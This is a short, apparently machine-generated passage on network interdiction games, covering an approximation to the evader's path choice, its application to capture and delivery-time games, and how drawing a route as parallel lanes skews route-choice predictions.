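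In a simpler version of the problem, the evader uses only paths with exactly one critical node, and every local optimum is global. If paths through several critical nodes never have more than a tenth of the total weight of the others, and the interdictor's rewards are never negative, the solution to this simpler problem achieves at least 83 percent of the best possible reward in the full problem.

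This method applies directly to the capture game, because each node adds x_n p_n to the evader's loss. Applying it to the delivery-time game requires a separate copy of each node for each minute.

Transport researchers use models of this kind to predict how people choose routes, but the predictions depend on how the network is drawn. If the map shows route A, one of two routes, as two parallel lanes with the same travel time and threat node, the models predict that an evader who finds all the options equally good takes A two-thirds of the time instead of half. The interdictor would then expect most evaders at node a, even though the journey has not changed.
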